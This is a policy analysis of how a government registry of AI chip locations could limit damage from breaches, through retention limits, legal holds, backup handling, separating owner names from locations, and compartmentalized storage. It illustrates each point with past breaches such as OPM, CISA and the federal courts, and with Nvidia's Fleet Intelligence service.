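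If plants had submitted material at a steady rate, a five-year retention period would have left about 28 percent of it in the system on the day of the intrusion, and a two-year period about 9 percent. Some of the older material was presumably still current, though, since a fence described in 2015 may still be standing. A rule that deleted everything 90 days after the program ended would have left no material to expose.

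CISA had a reason not to delete the records. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, and a single blocked vote in the Senate stopped the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). If CISA had emptied its database and Congress had then revived the program in the autumn, the agency would have had to collect sixteen years of files again. In September 2024 CISA still wanted the old records to be available to people with a need to know, according to a notice quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2024). A copy on a disconnected machine would have served both purposes, and a hacker who came in through a network device could not have reached it.

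An agency that runs a chip registry could easily be left holding records after its authority to collect them ends. If BIS had started collecting quarterly reports on large clusters under President Biden's order, it would still have had them when the order was revoked. A law that creates a registry can state what happens to the data if the law lapses. For example, it could require officials to move the data offline within 30 days and destroy it after two years unless the legislature acts.

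CISA had never collected contact details for the people it screened, so it had to ask their employers to warn them. Deleting records can cause a similar problem. If someone copies a registry in January, and the authority then deletes its records of companies that sold their last chips in February, it will no longer know whom to warn when it discovers the copying in June.

Deletion also works less well against an intruder who keeps access for a long time. If a registry deletes records after T days, an intruder who copies them once gets T days of history, while one who stays for D days can collect T + D days. With a 90-day retention period, a year of access yields 455 days of history. The CISA intruder had access for three days.

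### Export records and the time limit on prosecution

Export law suggests keeping records for much longer than 90 days. The Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rulebook, require exporters to keep their records for five years from the latest of the export, any re-export or diversion they know of, or the end of the transaction. The federal government also generally has five years to bring criminal charges or seek civil penalties. In a conspiracy, that period usually starts with the last act, so a case can cover older conduct. Congress doubled the period to ten years for sanctions violations in 2024, which could matter if a chip buyer is under sanctions.

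An authority that deleted transfer records after one year would have no copies of its own for most of the period in which it could still prosecute. It might accept that because exporters would still hold theirs. Relying on private copies fails when the exporter is the suspect. Lui allegedly owned the company that bought the servers, so he would have controlled the evidence against him. It also fails once a foreign middleman has disappeared.

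Five years is a reasonable upper limit for keeping the transfer history. Older records seldom support a charge, although officials could still use them to decide whether to add a company to the Entity List, which has no time limit. If the registry stores only moves, five years of history comes to 100,000 records, which would expose far less than five years of location checks. The registry could delete routine checks after 90 days or as soon as the next one succeeds. It should keep failed checks as long as transfers, because they may be the first sign of a diversion that takes two years to prove.

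US federal agencies may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. An agency running the registry would therefore have to settle its retention periods with the Archives before the registry opened.

### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends the deletion of particular records that may be needed in an investigation or lawsuit. The export rules already impose such holds on companies. Once BIS or another agency has asked for a record, the exporter may not destroy it without the agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. A registry with a short retention period would depend heavily on holds.

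European governments debated whether holds could replace general retention. Under a "quick freeze", a court orders a telecom company to start keeping a named suspect's data. A "quick freeze plus" also gives a judge access to whatever the company has not yet deleted. Most member states told the European Commission that neither was good enough, because a freeze can't recover what happened before it and is useless when there is no suspect yet. Hsu's case illustrates the first problem. If agents had placed a hold on his records on the day they stopped the Atlanta shipment, a 90-day registry would have preserved everything from 26 November onward and missed the shipment made the day before. With one-year retention, the same hold would have preserved his whole history.

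Holds can also reveal investigations. In a registry that deletes transfers after a year, a three-year-old transfer stands out, and an intruder who sorts the table by date gets a list of the companies under suspicion. Investigators should copy the held records into their own case files and let the registry delete its version on schedule. They also need to keep holds narrow. An order to preserve everything about chips in Malaysia would stop deletion for one of the countries where a breach might do the most damage, and nobody would have much incentive to lift it. It would help if holds expired after, say, six months unless a senior official renewed them.

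### Backups

Deleting a record from the live database doesn't delete it from last week's backup. GAO noted that the FBI removed records of approved gun sales from its live system after 80 days so that it could keep ten full days of backups without breaking the 90-day rule. The time a record spends in the live system plus the time backups are kept must not exceed the retention period. An authority that deletes records after 90 days but keeps its backups for a year is in effect retaining records for 455 days. Backups also often sit on a separate server that gets less attention from security staff.

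Deleting backups sooner makes it harder to recover a corrupted registry. If a fault or an attacker corrupts the registry and nobody notices for two weeks, ten days of backups will contain only corrupted copies. Losing the record of who holds which chips could be worse than leaking it, since missing entries would help smugglers. The authority can back up the current entries and the history separately, keeping backups of the entries for a year and of the history for ten days.

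The authority can also encrypt each month's history with a separate key and destroy the key when that month's records expire. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those on forgotten tapes, but only if the keys are not in the same backups as the data. Unencrypted copies that people make for their work, such as a spreadsheet that an analyst e-mailed to a colleague, remain readable.

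## Keeping identity apart from location

Even if a registry deletes its old records on schedule, each current entry still links a holder's name to a location. A designer can split each entry between two bodies, one keeping the name and the other the location, with a code connecting the two halves. The authority keeps every field, but a thief who steals one body's records can't tell who is where.

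### Issuing and opening a code

A name office could keep the table linking codes to owners, while a separate location office keeps codes, serial numbers and sites. The procedure could have six steps.

1. A company registers with the name office and gives its legal name, its ultimate parent and its end users. The office issues a random code, say 4471, and enters the pair in the link table.
2. The company files its serial numbers and its site with the location office under code 4471, without its name.
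3. The location office compares the filing with ping results and inspectors' counts. Suppose that 40 of the company's 2,000 chips stop answering pings for two weeks.
4. The location office asks for code 4471 to be opened. It states its ground but leaves out the address.
5. An official who works for neither office compares the ground with a list in the law, such as "more than 1 percent of a site's chips silent for more than ten days".
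6. If the ground is on the list, the name office gives an investigator the name behind 4471, and the location office gives the investigator the address. Both offices log the request. All the other codes stay closed.

The code must be random, because if it were a hash of the company's name, a thief could hash the names of a few thousand data center companies until one matched. The filing in step 2 can also identify the company, since an e-mail address or a login usually contains its name. The company could instead encrypt the filing so that only the location office can read it, and send it through the name office. The name office would still see the file's size. A list of 150,000 serial numbers is 75 times as long as a list of 2,000, so every company would have to pad its file to the same length.

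| Break-in at | What the thief gets | What the thief lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Name office | Owners, parents and end users, with their codes | Sites, quantities and serial numbers |
| Location office | Sites, quantities and serial numbers, with their codes | Owners, parents and end users |
| Investigators' files | Name and site for each opened code | Everything about unopened codes |
| Both offices | Everything | Nothing |

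Splitting each entry between a name office and a location office protects against some threats better than others. A criminal looking for companies to extort would need only the name office's list, which shows who has enough chips to be a worthwhile target. The location office's list would be more useful to a saboteur, who can attack a building without knowing who owns it. The split therefore does little to prevent physical attacks unless the location office also records regions instead of addresses. It is most effective at hiding the link between the two lists, such as which Chinese company rents which cluster in Malaysia.

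Separating identity from location gives inspectors an advantage over a registry in which operators keep their own addresses, because officials can open the code without contacting the holder and warning a smuggler.

Routine inspections weaken the split, because an inspector who visits a site can learn the owner's name from the sign on the building. If the location office's own staff visited all 100 sites in the model registry every year, they would soon know every owner. Another agency could supply the inspectors, give each of them only a few addresses, and report back to the location office by code.

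The grounds for opening a code also need to be chosen carefully. Suppose that 1 percent of chips break down or go into storage each year. A site with 2,000 chips would then have 20 go silent for innocent reasons, and a site with 150,000 would have 1,500. A rule that opened a code for any silent chip would open all 100 codes within the year, so identity and location would no longer be separate in practice. Tech Policy Press expects legitimate firms to spend time and money reporting false positives from any tracking system. A rule based only on percentages could miss large sales. With a 1 percent threshold, the owner of the largest kind of site could sell 1,500 chips, worth about $47 million at the 2025 price, without giving officials grounds to open the code. The location office could let holders explain breakdowns under their codes, which would settle most alarms without revealing a name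 but would also alert smugglers that someone had noticed.

The location office's records are enough to find undeclared clusters and notice missing chips, but checking a company against a limit also requires the name office's records. For example, if a Chinese company rents capacity at two linked data centers, the location office can add the two figures only if the name office has given both rentals the same code. The codes have to match even when the customers are subsidiaries with different names.

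Shell companies are harder to detect when one office holds names and another holds locations. Suppose a smuggler spreads its purchases across 12 of them. The name office might notice that all 12 have the same director, which is common among companies that use one incorporation agent. The location office might notice 12 codes at one address, which is common in a building with many tenants. The two facts together would be suspicious, but neither office would see both. The offices could use cryptographic matching to compare their records without showing them to each other, or the law could let the name office state a ground too.

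### The separation principle in medical research

Medical researchers have worked with split records for decades. A study of whether a drug taken in pregnancy affects children's health may need pharmacy, hospital and death records for the same people, but it doesn't need their names. In Australia, the agencies that combine such records follow the "separation principle", under which nobody who works with the names also sees the health data. Western Australia has run a linkage system since 1995, and Kelman, Bass and Holman (2002), in *Research use of linked health data*, set out a protocol that works roughly like this:

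1. Each hospital system or registry sends a linkage unit its patients' names, birth dates and addresses, with a record number but no health data.
2. The linkage unit works out which records belong to the same person and gives that person a code.
3. It returns the codes to each data holder, matched to the record numbers.
4. Each data holder removes the names, attaches the codes to the health data and sends the result to the researchers, who join the files by code.

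The codes differ between projects, so two research teams can't combine their files. A chip registry could likewise give the tax office or an energy ministry its own set of codes.

Matching errors can give one person two codes (a missed match) or two people one code (a false match). Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data*, tested the algorithm used to assign patient codes in English hospital statistics. They ran it on 166,406 admissions to pediatric intensive care and compared its matches with a separate registry that recorded which admissions belonged to the same patient. The algorithm made false matches in 0.2 percent of the cases where it should have found none, and it missed 4.1 percent of true matches. As a result, it understated the readmission rate by 3.8 percent.

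For a chip registry, a missed match is the dangerous error, because two subsidiaries of one parent get separate codes and the location office never adds up their chips. If a country had 200 pairs of related companies and the name office missed 4.1 percent of them, about eight pairs would go unnoticed. Honest companies should be easier to match than patients, since they have registration numbers and rarely misspell their own names. Dishonest companies would be much harder to match, because they might set up new identities to avoid being linked, which patients don't do. The dispute over who ultimately owns Megaspeed suggests how hard the name office's work could be.

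The other drawback is delay. Andrew and colleagues (2016), in a study of the Australian Stroke Clinical Registry, found that most of the state data sets took more than two years to arrive after the first application. Much of the delay came from approvals, because several ethics committees and data custodians each had to agree, and some of them worried about re-identification. For a chip registry, officials would have to open a code within hours, since two trucks can empty a 2,000-chip site in a day. The legislature could settle the approvals in advance by listing the grounds for opening a code and requiring someone to be on duty to apply them.

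Medical linkage offers no evidence about the last step, however, because researchers almost never need to turn a code back into a name. Enforcement depends on that step. If a hacker destroyed the link table, medical researchers could keep using the files they had, but a prosecutor with a list of missing chips would not know whom to charge. The name office therefore needs an offline copy of the link table, and must guard that copy too.

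### When an entry names its own owner

Codes work well in medicine partly because there are millions of patients, but large chip holders are few and differ greatly in size. In the model registry, region C has only one site with 150,000 chips. A thief who reads "code 4471, region C, 150,000 chips" can identify the holder without the link table, because anyone who follows the industry knows who built that data center.

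The same reasoning applies to other entries. Suppose the location office records only regions, and the thief has a list of owners and knows roughly each one's size and region, perhaps from the press.

| Owners who fit the coded entry | Entries | H100e | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 315,000 | 32% |
| 2 to 4 | 15 | 443,000 | 44% |
| 6 to 30 | 82 | 242,000 | 24% |

Even with codes, the owners of 76 percent of the capacity can each be narrowed to at most four candidates. Removing the region would not help the largest sites much, since an entry listing only "150,000 chips" would still leave four candidates. Applying the p-percent rule shows the same weakness in region C.

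Real sites would be easier to identify than these, because no two have exactly the same number of chips. If a company announces a cluster of 10,240 GPUs and the location file has one entry with 10,240, anyone reading the file can tell which company that entry's code stands for. The registry could round the quantities, but the location office also has the serial numbers, and a thief could count them to get the exact quantity.

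Serial numbers can also link a chip's location to its holder, because sellers know which serial numbers they shipped to whom. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Gigabyte confirmed the servers that turned up in Shanghai had originally gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer. A thief with the location office's file and one distributor's sales records could name every holder that had bought from that distributor. The location office could instead store a version of each serial number scrambled with a secret key. An inspector's scanner with the key could still check a label, but a thief with only the file could not match it to sales records.

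The best-known evidence on re-identification from location data concerns people. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of mobile-phone records that gave the hourly positions of 1.5 million people, to the nearest antenna. Four randomly chosen points of place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people, and two were enough for more than half. When the team made the data coarser by merging neighboring antennas and lengthening the time intervals, uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution. Taken at face value, that means data ten times as coarse would still single out about 79 percent as many people, since 10 to the power of −0.1 is 0.79.

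These figures don't carry over to data centers. People can be identified by the combination of places they visit. A data center has only one location, so a thief can't combine several points about it. The thief would have to identify it by its size, from among 100 data centers rather than 1.5 million people. Coarser data may therefore work better for small data centers than it did for telephone users. In region A, a 2,000-chip site has 29 others like it, and also knowing the date doesn't narrow them down.

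A chip holder, like a person, may be identifiable from a coded record of movements. A coded transfer history might show 512 chips reaching region D in March, 1,024 reaching region A in May and 256 leaving in August. A competitor who knew of two of those deals could probably find the buyer's code and then see all its other purchases. Changing each holder's code every year would split the history into shorter pieces, but matching scrambled serial numbers would still link them unless the registry changed those too.

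### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence holds

The nearest thing to a working registry of chip locations is Fleet Intelligence, a service run by Nvidia, which already knows many of the chips' owners. An agent, a small program on a customer's server, sends data about the server's GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. In December 2025 Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as opt-in and called the data "customer managed". By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it "will require" the service for all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States.

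TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the announcement gave no starting date and that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. Nvidia's leverage is commercial. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, an executive at the server company International Computer Concepts said his firm would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its Malaysian customers get approval for chips. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than there are at one of the largest sites in the model registry.

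Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 items the agent collects about each machine, not counting the measurements it sends continually. These items, the sign-up process and the service's other features together cover both identity and location, the two halves of a split entry.

| Half of the entry | What the service holds |
|---|---|
| Who | E-mail address, Nvidia account and enrollment application |
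| Which chips | Model, serial number and a unique identifier for each GPU |
| Where | Public internet address, machine name and "compute zone" |
| What the chips are doing | Utilization, memory use, power draw, temperature and faults |

The "who" row comes from Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. A compute zone is a group of machines in a similar place. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives data centers, states and countries as examples, so a zone can identify a specific site or only a country. Customers originally created the zones by hand. The agent has set them since versions 1.4.1 and 1.4.2, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*.

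The list of collected items contains no street address, coordinates or ping times. A public internet address usually indicates the country and often the city, but an operator can send its traffic through a computer somewhere else. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says the software locates a chip by timing messages, but the release notes give performance monitoring and troubleshooting as the purpose of the delay measurements they mention. Nvidia's documents therefore show that the service identifies a customer's chips and roughly where they connect to the internet, but not how it would detect a false location.

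Customers can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which would suit a BIS audit. The signature shows that nobody altered the report after Nvidia's service produced it, but the operator could have left the agent off some machines. The service can also check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so this check wouldn't work for any chip in the model registry.

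The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but Nvidia's *Settings* page lets the customer choose another period and lists no minimum. This is reasonable for a maintenance tool but unsuitable for enforcement, because a company under suspicion can decide how much of its history to keep. Even the default period would have erased any record of Greg Lui's alleged shipments by the time prosecutors charged him. Nvidia also gathers what it calls "anonymous signals" about faults across all installations. If those signals include the number of GPUs at a site, the largest customers would be about as easy to identify as the owner of the big site in region C.

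A thief could reach the data in several ways. A stolen administrator's login would expose the data on one customer's fleet. Customers' own programs can also retrieve all the service's data since version 1.6, which added a firewall and request limits. Customers can share their data with another organization, such as their cloud provider. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* recommends letting an administrator at that organization choose which of its people get access, which saves the customer work but makes it depend on the other organization's care. The worst case is a break-in at Nvidia, which could expose every enrolled customer's names, serial numbers and internet addresses, and up to a year of records showing when their chips were busy.

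Most of the data the maintenance service collects has nothing to do with diversion. BIS might need only a chip's serial number, its country, the date it last made contact and the result of its authenticity check. Nvidia could send those four items to an outside operator under a code and keep the customers' names itself, while customers who wanted the maintenance service kept sending the rest. Governments already look to Nvidia for buyers' names. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has urged the company to disclose which firms buy its GPUs.

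### One responsible body

CSET wants a single body to be responsible for each chip's intended location, check where the chip is, and report when it is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that receive reports, to avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia checking on its own customers. Centralizing is meant to guard against noncompliance, because if each reseller had to keep track of the chips it sold, the trail would end with the first one that lied or closed down. IAPS also argues that a centralized chip registry would make location checks more effective.

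The argument for centralizing is strong, and it conflicts less with keeping identity apart from location than it may seem to. Detecting a chip in the wrong place requires comparing its intended location with its measured location, and neither includes the owner's name. A central body could hold a serial number and an authorized region for every chip in the world without knowing who owned any of them.

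To keep identity apart from location, a registry has to store owners' names separately from both measured and intended locations. Suppose Nvidia were the responsible entity and a certified third party ran the servers. The third party would hold measured locations, and Nvidia would hold names, serial numbers and intended locations. Because honest owners' chips are where they are supposed to be, someone who stole Nvidia's records would have the names and could infer nearly all the real locations from the intended ones.

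A license application to BIS names the end user and the place where the chips will go, so for licensed exports BIS already has both the user's identity and the chips' location on file. A coded registry would protect little if a thief could get into the license files with the same password.

The server operator might also be able to work out names, because landmark servers receive the internet address from which a chip replies, and many blocks of addresses are publicly registered to named companies. A relay would hide the address but delay the reply, making the ping less accurate. The operator could delete the addresses after each ping, but staff or an intruder could copy them first.

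Separation would also slow officials most in the cases CSET's recommendation is meant for. When a chip passes through three resellers, the investigator may have to open three codes, each taking hours at best, and the last might lead to a shell company that no longer exists. A central file listing names beside serial numbers would show the whole chain at once.

An authority could keep names and locations in one file for new companies and resellers in places with known diversion, because speed matters there and many of them won't last long. Operators with several clean inspections would move to coded entries. A thief who got the combined file would then find mainly small and recent firms, some of them fronts, and not the established mid-sized operators, whom the codes protect best. The largest operators would gain almost nothing from codes, so the authority could leave them in whichever file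 was easier to run.

CSET suggests letting each responsible entity choose how to check locations at first, after which BIS could mandate the best method. Nvidia's service will probably be the most widely used by then, and it puts names and locations under one login. Companies would resist rebuilding a system that thousands of customers had installed, so BIS would find it easier to require them to keep names and locations separate from the start, as a condition for certifying whoever runs the servers.

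## Storing the records in separate compartments

Splitting an entry between a name office and a location office requires two bodies that don't report to the same head. An authority that must hold every field itself can still divide its data into compartments, each with its own keys, accounts and networks. Compartments protect against hackers and dishonest employees, but not against the authority itself, because its head could order staff to open them all.

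The authority can divide its records by region, by field or by case.

| Compartments by | What one compartment exposes | Who must open several |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Every field, for one region's sites | An official adding up a company's chips nationwide |
| Field | A few fields, for every site in the country | A prosecutor who needs serial numbers, buyers and dates |
| Case | Every field, for the entries in one investigation | An analyst matching buildings to declared sites |

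Dividing the records by field suits the way officials work, because each enforcement task needs only a few fields. But a saboteur who opened the address compartment would have every address in the country. Dividing by region avoids that. Dividing by case limits what each investigator can see, but the full records still have to be stored somewhere.

### How much a thief gets from one compartment

Suppose the model registry has one compartment for each of its five regions. A thief who opens region A's compartment gets the records for 45 percent of the listed capacity, while region E's holds the records for only 5 percent. The average is 20 percent, but a thief who can choose will start with A. Opening B as well brings the total to 68 percent, and adding C brings it to 85 percent.

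It would be better to split region A into two compartments than to make all the compartments equal by ignoring geography. Each half would have one giant site of 150,000 chips, three mid-sized sites of 15,000 and 15 small sites of 2,000. With that one extra compartment, the largest share of capacity that a thief could learn about from a single break-in falls from 45 percent to 23. Ignoring geography would allow five compartments with 20 sites and about 20 percent of the capacity each. Four would each hold one giant site, one mid-sized and 18 small ones, and the fifth would hold the other 12 mid-sized and 8 small sites. But region A's 38 sites would be scattered among the compartments, so the inspectors who work there would need all five keys, and a thief could get everything from one of their laptops.

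More compartments also mean more places to break into. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of a break-in every year, and the break-ins are independent. A single store would have a 5 percent chance per year of losing all the records. With five compartments, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent, while the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million. Either way, the authority loses records covering an average of 5 percent of the capacity per year.

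Storing the records in separate compartments replaces rare thefts of every record with more frequent thefts of some of them. This is probably worthwhile, because a thief gains more from a list that he knows is complete. The average number of records stolen falls only if the authority notices the first break-in and locks the other compartments in time.

All of this depends on the break-ins being independent. If one administrator's account opens all five compartments, and a hacker has a 1 percent chance of stealing it in a given year, the chance of a total loss that year is at least 1 percent. That is about 32,000 times the one in 3.2 million chance for independent break-ins.

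### Real and nominal divisions

The compartments are separate in name only if one password, machine or person can open all of them. Databases with different names on different servers can still share any of the following.

- Administrators: someone who maintains every database can usually read them all. In a letter objecting to broad access to the Interior Department's systems, Representatives Trahan and Huffman warned that the people who had it could delete logs and give others the same powers.
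- Logins: if one central server approves everyone's password, a hacker who controls that server can enter as anyone.
- Keys: five encryption keys in one file protect no better than one key. In the chemical-facility intrusion, the keys were out of the hacker's reach.
- Backups: a nightly copy of all five compartments on one server puts them back together.
- Software: if every compartment runs the same program, a flaw that opens one will probably open the others.

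An authority can test how well it has divided the registry by listing every account and machine and calculating what share of the records each one can reach. In the model registry, an inspector for region E should be able to reach 5 percent. If the technician who runs the backups can reach 100 percent, the compartments offer little protection against someone who steals the technician's password.

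Keeping the compartments truly separate is expensive. Five compartments with two administrators each, so that someone is always available, require ten people, while a single database might require two or three. Most authorities could not afford to write separate software for each compartment, so the compartments will still share some weaknesses.

### The personnel office breach

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, kept its records in two places when hackers stole them. Personnel files on 4.2 million current and former employees were in a data center run by the Interior Department. Background investigation files, which the government uses to decide on security clearances, covered 21.5 million people and were on OPM's own systems. GAO's *Information Security* (2017) puts the number of victims at 22.1 million, of whom 3.6 million were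 in both sets.

According to a chronology that Krebs on Security (2016) drew from a House report, the same undetected intruder took the background files in July and August 2014, took the personnel records that December, and targeted fingerprints in March 2015. *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (Dissent, 2015) relays an official timeline that also shows one sustained attack rather than two separate intrusions.

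Sylvia Burns, then Interior's chief information officer, explained how the hackers reached Interior's building through OPM at a hearing published as House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2015). They had stolen the login of an OPM user with special privileges and used it to cross a "trusted connection" between the two agencies. The agencies had encrypted the connection, which protects against eavesdropping but not against someone who logs in with a valid account. One stolen login therefore led to both stores, even though they were in different buildings and under different departments.

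If the personnel database had accepted only its own accounts, each protected by a second proof of identity such as a smart card, the intruder would have had to start again in December 2014. That would have protected only about 3 percent of the victims, because the background files alone covered the other 97 percent.

Another separation, between databases in Interior's data center, may have worked. The center also stored Interior's own data, and investigators found no evidence that the hackers had taken any of it. Burns believed that access controls had kept them out of the other databases, though she wanted to confirm this with her team. But Nextgov's *After Dodging the Bullet that Hit OPM, Interior ‘Owns’ Up* (2015) reports her saying that the hackers had moved across the facility's entire computer environment. Perhaps they did not want the other data. When a congressman asked her which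 explanation was right, she declined to guess at their motives.

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the breach was preventable and recommends that federal agencies move toward "zero trust", in which each system checks requests from inside the network as strictly as requests from outside it. In a chip registry, region B's database would check a request from region A's office as strictly as one from the internet.

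### The federal courts

The US federal courts kept secret documents in the same system that served the public. In *Statement of Honorable Michael Y. Scudder, Jr* (Scudder, 2025), the judge who chairs the judiciary's technology committee told Congress that the courts hold sealed indictments, search warrants and information about cooperating witnesses. Lawyers file documents in the courts' case management system, and anyone can look up court records in it through the PACER website. Scudder called both PACER and the case management system outdated and unsustainable because of cyber risks.

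The courts had already tried separating some of their records. In January 2021, after an earlier compromise of the system, the judiciary told courts to accept the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and to keep them on a computer not connected to the network. Most sealed documents stayed in the online system. In August 2025, U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* announced further restrictions in response to "recent escalated cyberattacks". An unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* said the new breach involved weaknesses related to the earlier attack.

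The Southern District of Florida responded by ordering lawyers to file sealed criminal documents on paper. By late September, more than 20 courts had issued orders that let lawyers file sealed documents online but barred anyone from viewing them electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). Paper filing separates the records more completely, because a document filed online still passes through the exposed system.

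If the courts had kept all sealed documents offline from 2021, a hacker who came in through the network could not have read the ones filed after that. Nobody outside the government can say how many documents this would have protected, because the official statements don't disclose what the hackers took. Senator Wyden complained to the Chief Justice that the courts' administrative office had refused to answer his questions even about the earlier hack.

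The courts also had something like regional compartments, since each court runs its own copy of the case management software. If those copies share flaws, a hacker who breaks into one can try the same method on the others. A chip registry that installed the same program in five regional offices would have the same weakness.

Leiserson (2025), in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*, sees a conflict between keeping court records confidential and keeping them available. Judges and lawyers have to read sealed documents during a case, so locking them away slows the work. The conflict is milder for a chip registry because holders file only a few times a year and officials rarely look at most entries. A holder could encrypt its filing with a key for its region's compartment and send it to a public server, which would pass it on to the compartment and delete its own copy. A thief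 who broke into that server would find only a few filings and couldn't read them.

### Duplicate serial numbers and the shared index

Storing records in separate compartments can protect them from thieves, but it can also hide fraud from officials. Suppose a company buys 4,000 chips, sends 2,000 to Shenzhen, and declares the other 2,000 twice, once at a site in region A and once at a site in region E. Each regional office sees a complete list of 2,000 chips. Before an inspection in region E, the company moves the remaining chips there in two trucks, and the inspector finds every serial number on a working chip. If the two offices are not allowed to compare their lists, neither will notice that the same serial numbers are on both.

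The remedy is a shared index of serial numbers, with no owners, sites or quantities.

1. Region A's office registers a chip and sends its serial number to the index.
2. When region E's office sends the same number, the index answers "already listed".
3. The index does not record which region listed the number, so region E's office asks the other four to search for it.
4. Region A's office finds it, and the two offices send inspectors to both sites on the same day.

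The index would also flag chips that were moved legitimately. If 2 percent of the model registry's chips move each year and half of those cross a regional border, 10,000 chips a year will look like duplicates, unless the old region has to release a serial number before the new one can list it. The index would also miss a company that made up serial numbers for its second site. Officials would have to compare the registry with the manufacturer's list of genuine numbers to find the fakes.

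A stolen copy of the index would reveal that the country has a million chips and give smugglers chip numbers to put on dummies. Anyone who also had a distributor's sales records could see which of the chips it sold had never been registered. A location office could prevent most of this by scrambling the numbers, but all five regions would need the same key for their versions of a number to match. If each office kept a copy of the key, a break-in at the weakest office would endanger the whole index, so a separate machine should hold the key and do the scrambling. An intruder who controlled that machine could still read the numbers as they arrived, and could tell a site's size from its batch unless the offices mixed numbers from several sites.

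An authority that finds a permanent index too risky could compare the five lists once a year on a computer with no network connection and then wipe the computer. The company in the example might then have almost a year before anyone noticed.

To check a company against a limit, officials need a more revealing index that lists each customer's code and capacity, so that they can add up what the company rents in different regions. A thief could use those two fields to rank all the customers by size.

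### Losses from barriers and losses from sharing

The US government has suffered badly both from keeping records apart and from pooling them. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes what happened when agencies did not combine what they knew. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put either man on the government's watch list until late August 2001. Mihdhar had left the country by then, and no one stopped him when he flew back into New York that July. Both men were among the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11, 2001.

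In August 2001, an FBI criminal investigator asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers. His colleagues told him he could not because of rules separating intelligence from criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission found that they had misunderstood the rules and that he could have taken part. Officials who fear breaking a rule may withhold more information than it requires, so the law governing a registry should state plainly what its regional offices may tell each other.

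The Commission recommended that agencies keep their own databases but let other agencies search them, with controls on access to the data instead of the network. A watch list works much like the serial number index, since a border officer can check a name without seeing the file behind it.

U.S. agencies shared more information with one another after the September 11 attacks. The State Department, for example, put its diplomatic cables in a database on a Defense Department network for secret material that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In the spring of 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used an automatic download program to copy more than 250,000 of them. WikiLeaks began publishing the collection that November. Fewer than 7,000 of the cables came from the embassy in Baghdad, so if analysts in Iraq had been able to open only that embassy's cables, the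 leak would have been less than 3 percent of its actual size.

Neither case shows how often such losses happen, and both resulted from extreme arrangements. The CIA had told the border authorities nothing about two names, while the State Department had given a distant analyst the full text of every record in the database. A registry can choose something between these extremes, such as sharing a chip's serial number without the rest of its entry.

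Divisions that get in the way of work may not last. In the 2000s, after a lawsuit over money that the Interior Department held in trust for Native Americans, about five of its bureaus were cut off from the internet for about six and a half years. Other bureaus put barriers around their networks for fear of being disconnected too. When the department reconnected the bureaus in 2008, staff struggled to do basic daily work together, so it began joining the networks. Its inspector general later found nearly 3,000 serious vulnerabilities in publicly accessible computers that had not been isolated from the internal networks. Burns gave this history when a congressman asked her why the public computers and internal networks were not separate.

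### Emergency access, logs and query limits

An inspector who follows a truck from region A into region E on a Saturday night can't wait until Monday for permission to open region E's records. The registry needs emergency access, but a single key to all the records would defeat the purpose of separating them. The authority could require two officials from different offices to approve each request. Approval would open only one region's records for 24 hours, and the authority would notify that region's head at once. An auditor would review each use within a week. Hospital record systems often have an emergency override, and hospitals have found that some staff come to use it routinely. If officials need emergency access every week, the authority has probably divided the records in the wrong places.

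The authority can use access logs to see which compartments an intruder opened. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that OPM had logged its network activity so poorly that investigators will never know everything the hackers took. Without logs, an authority that found a break-in at region E would have to assume that the intruder had the records for all five regions, and warn every holder.

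Access logs should be on a machine that the compartments' own administrators can't alter, and they have to be kept for longer than an intruder can stay hidden. Intruders began stealing OPM's background investigation files in July 2014, and the Department of Homeland Security did not warn the Interior Department until April 2015, so a log kept for 90 days would no longer have covered the first theft. But a log of the sites that officials have looked up is close to a list of suspects, so it needs its own compartment, and staff should not be able to browse it.

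Query limits restrict how many records an account can open in a day. At 100 cables a day, Manning would have needed almost seven years to copy 250,000. In the model registry, a limit of 1,000 serial numbers a day would not hinder an inspector who needs 59, but an intruder would need 1,000 days to copy all one million.

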